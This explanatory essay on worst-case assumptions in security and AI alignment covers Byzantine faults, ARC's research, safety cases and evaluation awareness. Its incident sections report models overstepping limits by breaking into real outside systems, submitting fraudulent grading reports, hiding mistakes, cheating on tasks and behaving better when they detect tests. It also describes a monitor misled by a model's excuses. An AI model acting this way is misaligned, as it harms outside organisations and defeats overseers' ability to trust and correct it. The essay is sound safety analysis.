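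Computer scientists can sometimes calculate exactly how much more equipment a system needs if its designers assume an opponent. Organisations keep copies of important records on several machines in case one fails. In the mildest kind of failure, a machine stops. In a Byzantine fault, a machine may do anything, including giving different answers to different people. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Classically, a system needs 2f + 1 machines to survive f machines that stop, and 3f + 1 to survive f that behave arbitrarily.

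Suppose f = 1 and a withdrawal reduces a bank balance from £100 to £40. Messages may be slow, and the system cannot tell a stopped machine from a late one, so it cannot require a reply from every machine. The customer signs each withdrawal electronically, so a faulty machine can hide a withdrawal but cannot invent one.

With three machines, A, B and C, the system waits for two replies. Suppose A and B record a £60 withdrawal from a £100 balance while C is slow. Later the bank asks for the balance and hears only from B and C. C still has £100, but B has the newer signed record of £40, so the bank uses that. This always works if machines fail only by stopping, because any two pairs of the three machines share a machine. But if an opponent controls B, it can also report £100, and the customer can spend the same money twice.

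Adding a fourth machine solves the problem. The system now waits for three replies out of four, and any two groups of three have at least two machines in common. At most one of those is faulty, so at least one working machine will report the withdrawal.

The same reasoning applies to any system of n machines in which up to f may be faulty. The system can wait for only n − f replies, and any two groups of that size have at least n − 2f machines in common. If faulty machines simply stop replying, one machine in common is enough, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If they can give false answers, the machines in common must include one that works correctly even if f of them are faulty. That requires n − 2f to be at least f + 1, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

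Assuming treachery therefore requires one extra machine when f is 1 and ten extra when f is 10. These figures depend on the other assumptions, and fewer machines may be enough if every message arrives on time. They also depend on no more than f machines failing together. If all four run the same software, an attacker who can corrupt one can probably corrupt them all. The same problem arises when copies of one AI model check each other, because whatever makes one copy misbehave may make the others overlook the misbehavior.

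### The security mindset

Finding these weaknesses takes an unusual way of thinking. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) remembers opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card to send to the company for some. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the easier part of the security mindset, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine attacks and block each one. The harder part is to look for assumptions in one's own reasoning that might be wrong, and to find a design that doesn't depend on them.

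His main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the encryption key somewhere else. Hiding seven keys would add little, since a trick that reveals one hidden file would probably reveal the rest. It is better for the computer to store only a scrambled version of each password, made with a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When someone types a password, the computer scrambles it and compares the result with the stored version. A thief who reads the whole file still can't recover a password from it unless that password was easy to guess.

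Yudkowsky applies the same idea to AI systems that can improve themselves. He once discussed how to stop such a system from doing too much unsupervised thinking after an overnight breakthrough, and the other person said such fast improvement seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed. The system could measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer checked it. The design would then be safe whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond, as long as the measurement and the suspension worked.

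The argument is strongest when designers lose little by doing without an assumption, as with passwords. A developer who refused to rely on any assumption about a model's behaviour would have to give up most uses of the model.

### A hostile model or an unlucky draw

Some AI failures involve no opponent. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) argues that researchers often confuse facing an opponent with drawing from possibilities that happen to be mostly bad. He separates both from other reasons to plan for the worst, such as wanting a solution that works in every case, as cryptographers do.

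Suppose a misaligned model proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden traps. Shlegeris expects the model to find a harmful action that they miss. The rarity of disastrous actions doesn't protect against this, because the model is searching for one.

Training a model is different. Developers make many small changes to the model's internal numbers, each meant to improve its score on some task. This process, known as gradient descent, may produce a misaligned model, but it is not designed to. Shlegeris therefore thinks the risk depends on how common misaligned models are among those that training could produce, not on whether any exist. If half of those models were aligned, he says, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. An opponent choosing from the same models would always pick a misaligned one.

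The distinction affects which safety work is worth doing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2% of training runs produce a misaligned model, and that such a model could get past its overseers in 100 ways. A training method that prevents 90% of the misaligned models cuts the risk to 0.2%. Blocking 90 of the 100 ways past the overseers may hardly reduce the risk, because a capable model will use one of the ten that remain.

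The overall risk is the chance that training produces a misaligned model multiplied by the chance that such a model gets past its overseers. Developers should estimate the chance of misalignment as accurately as they can, as an insurer estimates the chance of a fire. When they test the overseers, they should assume the model is hostile, because only a hostile model would be trying to get past them. If hostile models are unlikely, that is a reason to spend less on oversight, but not to test it against a friendlier model.

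Training favours whatever earns a high score, so if the program that does the scoring has a flaw, training will tend to exploit it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), explains that when the scoring program fails to detect that a model has cheated, it rewards the model anyway, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. Yudkowsky makes the general point in his dialogue that strong selection for a particular result finds the weak spots, whether or not an adversary is behind it. Developers should therefore check a scoring program as carefully as if someone were attacking it.

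### Is machine learning like computer security?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects much of the comparison with computer security. He argues that in security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method gives models good values 99% of the time, gradient descent will not adapt to defeat it. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

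Pope also points out that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a security system. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance, or double its size, and it usually still works. But swapping two steps of an encryption procedure usually produces nonsense or, worse, a serious security flaw. He concludes that intuitions from security may be a poor guide to machine learning.

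Pope also doesn't think a model has to withstand every possible input. Extreme pain or starvation could make any decent person behave badly, but decent people try to stay out of such situations, and a well-trained model could likewise try to avoid inputs that would make it misbehave. When Pope wrote, it was users, not ChatGPT itself, who were constantly searching for inputs that would make ChatGPT break its rules.

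Pope accepts that a misaligned model, once it existed, would be an opponent. He and Shlegeris therefore agree about much of this but dispute how often training goes wrong and whether developers would notice. A 99% success rate is less reassuring when the remaining 1% could be a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of danger would justify the safeguard, which was worth building at anything above 0.8%. Developers would also find it hard to know that the rate was 99%, because a misaligned model that wanted to pass its tests might look just like an aligned one.

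Another reply is that good results with today's models may not carry over to more capable ones. In the discussion of *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose*, one contributor imagines that every AI smarter than humans is deceptive, but turns on people only when doing work they would find extremely hard to oversee. In that case, developers could see years of good behaviour from weaker models and learn little about the stronger ones.

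That is possible, but a thought experiment is not evidence that it will happen. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, which they say relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. Their objection is serious for anybody predicting disaster, but a designer needs much less certainty and only has to think hostility is likely enough to justify a safeguard. That estimate has to come from evidence about real models.

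### How likely is a hostile model today?

In 2026, AI companies published several cases of models misbehaving without anyone trying to make them. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examined four from security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into the real systems of outside organisations.

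Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what the models had done, no coordination between them and no goal beyond the assigned task. A search of about 481 million records found no other cases of similar severity. The assessment does not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported.

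Recklessness explains most of this, but some details are more troubling. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When questioned later, it was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic at first judged the models more leniently. In July it reported three of the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

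One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the same mistake. When Anthropic ran it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Given only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight, but its excuses misled the monitor as well as a deliberate lie would have. A team that assumed a hostile model would have tested the monitor against persuasive excuses and might have found this weakness before the incident.

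OpenAI's cases include more deception. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19, most of them from May or June. Forlini describes two in which a model questioned whether its actions were ethical or permitted, then went ahead. In another, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that models in an earlier batch hid their mistakes.

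In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test (Fortune, 2026). Bengio suggested that his account of rewarded cheating might explain the attack. A simulation by Anthropic gives this idea some support. None of the released models Anthropic tested carried out a simplified form of the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs.

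Models have deceived people and broken into systems without permission, but there is much less evidence that any of them has a lasting aim of defeating its developers. In most of these cases, the model seems to have been trying to finish a task or get a good score, and the restrictions were in its way. The blogger TheZvi still finds this worrying. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, he describes getting around restrictions to finish a task, when the user obviously would not want it, as the classic alignment failure. His concern is reasonable from a designer's point of view, since a capable model trying hard to get a high score may search for gaps as thoroughly as one trying to escape.

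A lack of evidence for scheming is also only as informative as the methods for detecting it are reliable. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, which predates the summer's incidents, reports that OpenAI's monitoring had produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for dangers such as coherent scheming. Suppose a developer initially sees a 5% chance that a model is scheming. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2.6% if the monitor would catch a scheming model half the time, but only to 4.5% if it would catch one a tenth of the time.

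Detection may not be very reliable. OpenAI did not learn of three of the June incidents until August or September. Fortune also reports that the written reasoning of the company's newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Outsiders have even less information. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that companies often publish too little about an incident for others to interpret it easily.

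There is now evidence that capable models sometimes try to get round their restrictions, so developers no longer need to treat this as a conservative assumption. When Anthropic gave models a simulated task that was impossible to complete within the rules, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. Those rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the test tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Even so, together with the real incidents, they justify isolating test systems, limiting permissions and building monitors that judge a model by its actions.

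Assuming that a model is patiently hiding its aims is still conservative. Developers need that assumption mainly for safeguards that only a patient opponent would defeat, such as a safety test that a model could pass by recognising it and behaving well until it ended.

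## Research that starts from the hardest case

Researchers also use conservative assumptions to decide what to study. While a company might assume its model is hostile in order to choose safeguards for it, a researcher may assume the same thing because it makes a better research problem, whether or not hostile models are likely.

### Solving the hard case first

A method that works under harsh conditions should also work under milder ones, just as a watch that works 100 metres under water will also work in the rain. The converse often fails. If a method scores at least 90 on every case, it must average at least 90, however often each case turns up. But a method that averages 90 over ten cases might score 100 on nine of them and zero on the tenth.

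The invention of public-key cryptography is a good example of research that starts from the hardest case. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a key beforehand, in person or by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a key even if someone overhears every message they send.

In an example with tiny numbers, Ann and Ben openly agree on 2 and 101. Ann secretly picks 9, divides 2⁹ by 101 and sends Ben the remainder, which is 7. Ben secretly picks 13, does the same with 2¹³ and sends Ann his remainder, 11. Ann then raises 11 to the power 9, and Ben raises 7 to the power 13. Each divides by 101, and both get a remainder of 75, which becomes their key. The eavesdropper has seen 2, 101, 7 and 11, but neither secret number. He could try every possible power here, but that would be hopeless with numbers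 hundreds of digits long.

Most messages have no eavesdropper, so the assumption that a spy hears every message was usually false. It was still useful because it was simple and covered every milder case, such as a spy who hears only half the messages. Failing to find a way to protect messages under this assumption would also have been informative, since it would have suggested that people needed to keep spies off the line instead.

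The argument works only if the hard case includes the easier ones. A system that is safe from a spy who hears everything is also safe from one who hears less, but a coat designed for the Arctic is no use in the desert. A case may also be the hardest in only one respect. Diffie and Hellman's spy, for example, listens but does not interfere. A spy who can replace messages could pose as Ben to Ann and as Ann to Ben, and read everything, so designers must also give people a way to prove who they are.

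### Christiano's method

In *My research methodology* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied this approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most ways of preventing this depend on facts nobody yet knows, such as what large neural networks will learn. Christiano looked for a training method that would work however those facts turned out. The resulting AI also had to be about as useful and affordable as one trained in the ordinary way.

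His method is a loop:

1. Propose a way of training an AI system.
2. Look for any plausible story in which the system becomes egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.
3. Add detail to the story, to see whether it contradicts itself or something known about the world.
4. If the story survives, revise the proposal or replace it, and start again.

The search for a leap-year rule works in much the same way. A programmer might start with "every year divisible by 4", then exclude years divisible by 100 because 1900 wasn't a leap year, then restore years divisible by 400 because 2000 was. The programmer can reject a rule after one counterexample, without knowing how often it fails. That is why Christiano expected to make faster progress on paper than by studying how each method behaves in practice. But while a computer can check the final leap-year rule against the calendar's whole 400-year cycle,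 nobody can check a method against every possible story about an AI.

Christiano describes three rounds of the loop. In the first, an AI predicts what its cameras would show if it followed various plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan it expects them to rate highest. In the failure story, the AI finds a way to tamper with the cameras, so people see appealing fake footage and rate it above anything that could really happen.

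In the second proposal, AI assistants point out what the human raters have missed. This could fail if the main AI's understanding of the world came from a search too large for the assistants to repeat or break into parts. The assistants would then be unable to tell the raters what was happening out of the cameras' view.

In the third proposal, the AI must make its predictions using a description of the world that people can understand. In the first story about how this could fail, an AI simulates the world atom by atom and never needs concepts such as "person" or "camera". Christiano found a contradiction in this story, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. A weaker objection remains, because an AI could still use concepts that are simpler than human ones and very different from them.

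The loop can end well if researchers reach a precise proposal that nobody can break, which they then build and test, or if the failure stories combine into an explanation of why the task is impossible. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He did not expect a proof of safety, and he thought that practical work would eventually far exceed the theory. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter.

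### Getting a model to report what it knows

Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. That December, it published a report on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) explains the problem using the example of a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict that the footage will look normal, even though its internal picture of events includes the tampering. The aim is to get the model to report the tampering.

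The obvious approach, training the model on questions whose answers people know, may not make it honest. If the trainers use 10,000 clips in which they can see for themselves whether the money is safe, a model that reports what it has worked out will answer every question correctly, but so will one that predicts what a person watching the footage would say. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, and in those cases the trainers cannot supply the right answer. Ordinary training might well produce the honest model, but Christiano's method requires researchers to assume it could produce the other one, and to find a training method that rules it out.

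ARC asked the public for ideas in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. None of the proposals solved the problem. By October 2024, ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its original report.

ARC had turned to finding the reasons behind a model's outputs. Security footage of a bank vault normally looks fine because the money is there. If a burglar has tampered with the camera, the footage looks fine for a different reason, and a tool that could detect the difference would raise the alarm without anyone asking the model a question. ARC tried the idea on a very simple example, the gliders in the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and gliders are patterns that move across it.

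In 2025 ARC chose a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes it as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks produce. Sampling means running a network on many random inputs and counting the results. As in the earlier payment system example, random inputs seldom reveal a rare failure, and some failures would never appear. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

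ARC wants to calculate such probabilities from the network's internal structure. A single artificial neuron shows how this can work. Many neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows the standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006, and cutting that error to a tenth would take a hundred times as many inputs.

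ARC first tested its methods on small language models of one to four layers. *Low probability estimation* reports that the methods beat plain sampling but lost to cleverer forms of sampling that didn't use the network's internal structure. The team then moved to simpler networks.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. To estimate a network's average output, the method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. The advantage was larger for rarer events. Wu and colleagues also proved, for a somewhat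 different type of neuron, that when the required accuracy is high enough, their method beats sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the network.

ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low, but this is still far off. In a discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. The 2026 theorem also describes performance averaged over random networks, so the method could do badly on some of them. Good average performance is a lower standard than the one Christiano set in 2021, which was to reject any algorithm if there is a plausible story about how it eventually breaks down. ARC still gives that standard on its website.

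Christiano now gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% was for finding a strategy that looked sound on paper, with no deadline, so the two aren't directly comparable. Five years of work have produced a better-defined problem and a result about untrained networks, but no way to get a model to report the information it holds.

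### Too expensive, too simple or impossible

A solution to the hard case may work in easier cases but be impractical. Claude Shannon proved that a cipher can be safe from an enemy with unlimited computing power only if the key is at least as long as the message. An hour-long video call might use a gigabyte of data, so the callers would have to exchange a gigabyte of key beforehand. A modern cipher needs only a 16-byte key. An enemy with unlimited computing power could in principle break it, but people use it because their real enemies have limited computers.

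Christiano counts a method as a failure if it makes an aligned system too expensive to compete. Even so, he says, researchers might prove that an aligned system costs only a limited amount more than an ordinary one, and still need experiments to learn whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. A team working on the hardest case may also overlook an easier answer. ARC acknowledges that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

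Christiano's hard cases also tend to be simple, such as a model that reasons by strict logical deduction. Real networks are much messier, so a method that handles these cases won't necessarily handle realistic ones, whereas a defence against a spy who hears everything also works against a spy who hears half. In the discussion of *My research methodology*, one commenter worries that solutions will work on such toy cases and then fail in practice. Christiano thinks that a method that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complicated reasoning too. That seems right, and it makes toy cases a good way to reject proposals. Christiano accepts that some proposals that pass them may still not work, and he would then move on to harder examples.

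The hard case may also be impossible to solve. David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over every pattern the world could follow. If a light has flashed red three times and every sequence of red and green is equally likely, the next flash is as likely to be green as red. If an opponent instead chooses the colour after hearing the learner's guess, every guess will be wrong. All methods then do equally badly, so a foolish one is as good as any other in the worst case.

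Researchers can often avoid this problem by settling for a weaker guarantee. Suppose 1,000 forecasters predict each flash, and one of them is always right. A learner who follows the majority of the forecasters who have not yet been wrong will make at most nine mistakes, however the opponent chooses the colours. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining forecasters, and nine halvings leave only one. The guarantee depends on the assumption that one forecaster is perfect. Similarly, when every proposal looks doomed, Christiano allows himself to add an assumption, and then drops the stories that conflict with it.

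It is unclear whether preventing egregious misalignment is more like guessing the colour or following the forecasters. One commenter objects that misalignment is the default result of optimising hard for almost anything. Christiano replies by comparing the task to making sure that a program for unzipping files never starts recording the user's keystrokes. He thinks good programmers should be able to guarantee that, whatever the facts about file compression. Another commenter points out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone who bet on real bridges standing would consistently win. The reply was that somebody has to be able to sketch a bridge that stands, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI.

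A commenter, Ofer, describes how any plan that uses AI models to help align other models could fail. The helper must be capable enough to be useful and simple enough for people to be sure it is safe, and perhaps no model is both. Ofer notes that evolution does not seem to have produced a creature with both traits anywhere between the first mammals and humans. This is only an analogy, since evolution wasn't selecting for that combination, but many alignment plans assume that such a model can exist.

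One of Christiano's biggest concerns about the method is that it may not be feasible. He is optimistic partly because he thinks researchers in theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't, though he admits that alignment is much less precisely defined than most problems in that field. Since 2021, ARC has so far neither solved the problem nor found out why it can't.

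### What counts as plausible?

The method depends heavily on which stories count as plausible. If any logically possible story counts, every proposal will fail, but if only likely ones count, the researcher is no longer studying the hardest case. When a commenter raised this, Christiano replied that there was no need to draw a firm line. He treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

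Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano decides that a story is convincing enough to justify abandoning a proposal. Shah could see a story that would apply to any proposal, in which the AI learns a habit that works everywhere except in a situation the designers failed to think of, where it leads to disaster. Christiano said he would want to know what the habit was and why it would kill people. But he agreed that deciding how much detail to demand takes judgement, and Shah said he didn't feel able to apply the method himself.

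This makes the results hard to interpret, because one researcher who can't think of a way for a proposal to fail may have missed something. Cryptographers deal with the same problem by publishing their ciphers and letting strangers try to break them for years. Even a mathematical proof covers only the attacks its author considered. Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, asked why the field's history hadn't made Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe the attacks a security proof leaves out, and that people fail to fix these gaps mainly because they don't care enough.

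The exchange with Shah also suggests that the loop can be slower than it sounds. Christiano remembers discussing a difficulty with his second proposal, the one with AI assistants, at a workshop in about 2016. The difficulty was how people who know only one language could supervise a translation. In mid-2017 he still thought the approach might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he had decided that it needed fundamentally new ingredients. Some of the delay was because he was doing mostly practical work in those years, but a counterexample also can't save time until the researcher recognises it as one.

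### Where extra work counts most

Another reason to work on worlds that are worse than expected is that research matters most where the outcome is still in doubt. If success is nearly certain or nearly impossible, a little more work will hardly change the result. This reason holds even if the solution doesn't carry over to easier worlds.

A common way to model this is with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Let x be the progress that researchers have made minus the difficulty of the problem, both measured on some suitable scale. The chance of success is

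p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

and a small increase in x raises p in proportion to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. So a little extra work does about 25 times as much good at even odds as at either extreme.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue about security, applies the logistic success curve to a company building drones that buy and sell goods. An investor asks an expert to advise the head of the company, who doesn't take security seriously. The expert puts the odds against the drones being secure at a million to one. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which is still practically hopeless. She says a project with a 15% chance would be much more worth helping.

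| Chance of success now | p × (1 − p) | Chance if the odds improve fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.8% |
| 15% | 0.13 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 97.8% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.8% |

Yudkowsky's dialogue deals with hopeless projects, and Shlegeris extends the argument to optimists. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy and a 20% chance that it is hard, and that the world has a 99% chance of success if it is easy and a 50% chance if it is hard. Work that helps only in the easy world is worth 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. Work that helps only in the hard world is worth 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, which is about six times as much. The researcher should therefore plan for the hard world, even though they think it is only a quarter as likely as the easy one.

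For a pessimist, the advice reverses. If the likelier world has a 1% chance of success instead of 99%, the calculation gives the same result, and the researcher should work on the less likely world, where the chance is 50%. The logistic argument therefore supports a conservative assumption only for people who are fairly optimistic. Pessimists who followed it would assume a better situation than the one they expect, which would be a dangerous way to design a safeguard.

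A researcher who works on the hard world because extra effort counts for more there also has to defend the claim that this world is reasonably likely. A cryptographer doesn't need a similar claim, because they can say the method will work whether or not anyone is listening. In the example, working on the hard world stops being the better choice if its probability falls below about 4%.

The calculation leaves out several things. If everyone follows it, researchers will concentrate on the worlds near even odds, and easier work may remain in the others. Failure may be worse in some worlds than in others. Skills and organisations built for one world are often useful in another, which makes the choice less important. The figure of 25 times also depends on the assumption that success follows a logistic curve, and nobody has measured the curve for AI alignment.

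Christiano uses similar reasoning in his 2026 case for ARC, *Returning to ARC*. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and he describes ARC's research as a backup plan for that possibility. He thinks most technical people should, by default, work instead on preventing developers from applying existing methods badly, which may happen even where those methods could work. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the overall risk by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

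Pessimists can easily take the logistic argument too far. A researcher who sees little hope might assume that AI progress will slow down, then that models will be easy to understand, then that companies will cooperate. Each assumption may be reasonable, but five independent assumptions that each have an even chance of being true will all hold only about 3% of the time. That is below the 4% threshold in the example above, so the researcher would do more good by working on the nearly hopeless world.

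## Assumptions chosen because they are easier to check

A bank has no good way to measure how honest its cashiers are. It can interview them and check their references, but a thief would try to do well at both. So a bank may assume that any one cashier might steal, fit its vault with two locks, and give the keys to different people. It then relies on who holds the keys, which it can easily check.

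Some AI researchers defend conservative assumptions on the grounds that they make safety easier to check. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model has hidden aims, so a developer can assume that it does and base the safety argument on facts that are easier to establish. This makes sense as long as it is easier to show that a model could do little harm even with hidden aims than to show that it has none.

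### What a model can do and what it would do

A developer can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once. Proving that it lacks one is harder, since poor instructions alone can make a model fail a task. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest training the model on examples of people doing the task. If it still fails, it very probably lacks the ability, although they warn that researchers do not fully understand when such training works. Developers can also leave a margin by testing the model on a much easier version of a dangerous task. If it fails even that, small improvements after release are unlikely to make it dangerous.

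A model's disposition is what it would do if it had a real opportunity to cause harm. Ordinary testing is weak evidence of this when the harmful behaviour is rare. If a model completes n independent trials without misbehaving, a developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure, because a model whose true rate was exactly one in a million would still have a 5% chance of passing them all.

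Even three million trials would help only if they resembled real use. A model that behaved well because it detected that it was being tested would pass them all, and so would a trustworthy model. Capability tests have a similar problem, since a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. But developers can train the model further on the task and see whether its score rises. They have no equally direct way to find out what a model would do when nobody was checking.

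### Four kinds of safety argument

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing adopted them after their own disasters. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that the system meets it.

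*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of a safety case: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the conditions under which it holds. Its example of an objective is that an AI system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four types, which they illustrate with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. In each type, the developer concedes something unfavourable and has to prove something else.

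| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer concedes | What the developer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is a baby | The model or its users may be hostile, with nothing to restrain them | They still could not cause a catastrophe |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The model might cause a catastrophe if it were free, and may try to | The restrictions would stop it |
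| Trustworthiness | The robber is committed to obeying the law | The model could cause a catastrophe | It would not do so |
| Deference | A trusted security manager says so | People may be unable to judge the model's safety themselves | The AI advisers who judge it are competent and honest |

Inability and control arguments require no claim about the model's motives, so they suit a developer who cannot measure those motives. In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model and some of its users will pursue their best strategy for causing harm. Some researchers test safeguards this way, as if the model were working against them. The developer may still assume that a second model monitoring the first is reliable, but must then argue separately for trusting it.

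Unlike the other two arguments, a trustworthiness argument needs a favourable claim about the models' motives. Clymer and colleagues try to narrow that claim. Suppose a catastrophe would require three models to misbehave at once, and each misbehaves in one task in a thousand. If their failures are independent, all three will misbehave together about once in a billion tasks. But if they are all waiting for the same opportunity, they could fail together as often as any one of them does. The developer can therefore tolerate occasional lapses by single models and concentrate on ruling out shared causes of failure. The hardest shared cause to rule out is that the models are only pretending to be safe.

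Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move to those further down the table as models became more capable. They rated tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but doubted that inability arguments would last, because a model that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities. Once those arguments fail, a developer who still assumes the model is hostile has to rely on restrictions, and very capable models may find ways around them that no tester thought of. Eventually the developer may have to restrict the model so heavily that it has little use, or go back to gathering evidence about its motives.

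### Models that recognise a test

That evidence is weaker if models can tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured how well 12 models could do this. They collected 746 records of AI models, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical need or to measure performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

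Li and colleagues then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 50%. The models' results ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model in each company's family did best. For Google's models, the figure rose from 76% to 87%.

These results show what models can do when asked directly. Models may not think about the question otherwise, and they could also answer dishonestly. Some models do raise the subject unprompted, as Li and colleagues note. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Counting such remarks can miss many cases in which a model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. It could still recognise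 them nearly as well as the original.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that what open-weight models (those anyone can download) wrote about being tested had little effect on their answers. But Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. Anthropic got a similar result by altering Sonnet 4.5's internal workings to make it less likely to say it was in a test. The altered model was in some cases more likely to misbehave, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

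Models' tendency to behave better when told they are being tested may be growing. In November 2026, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53%, and that of its successor, Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%. A developer who saw only the 7% would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the line by a factor of nearly five. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

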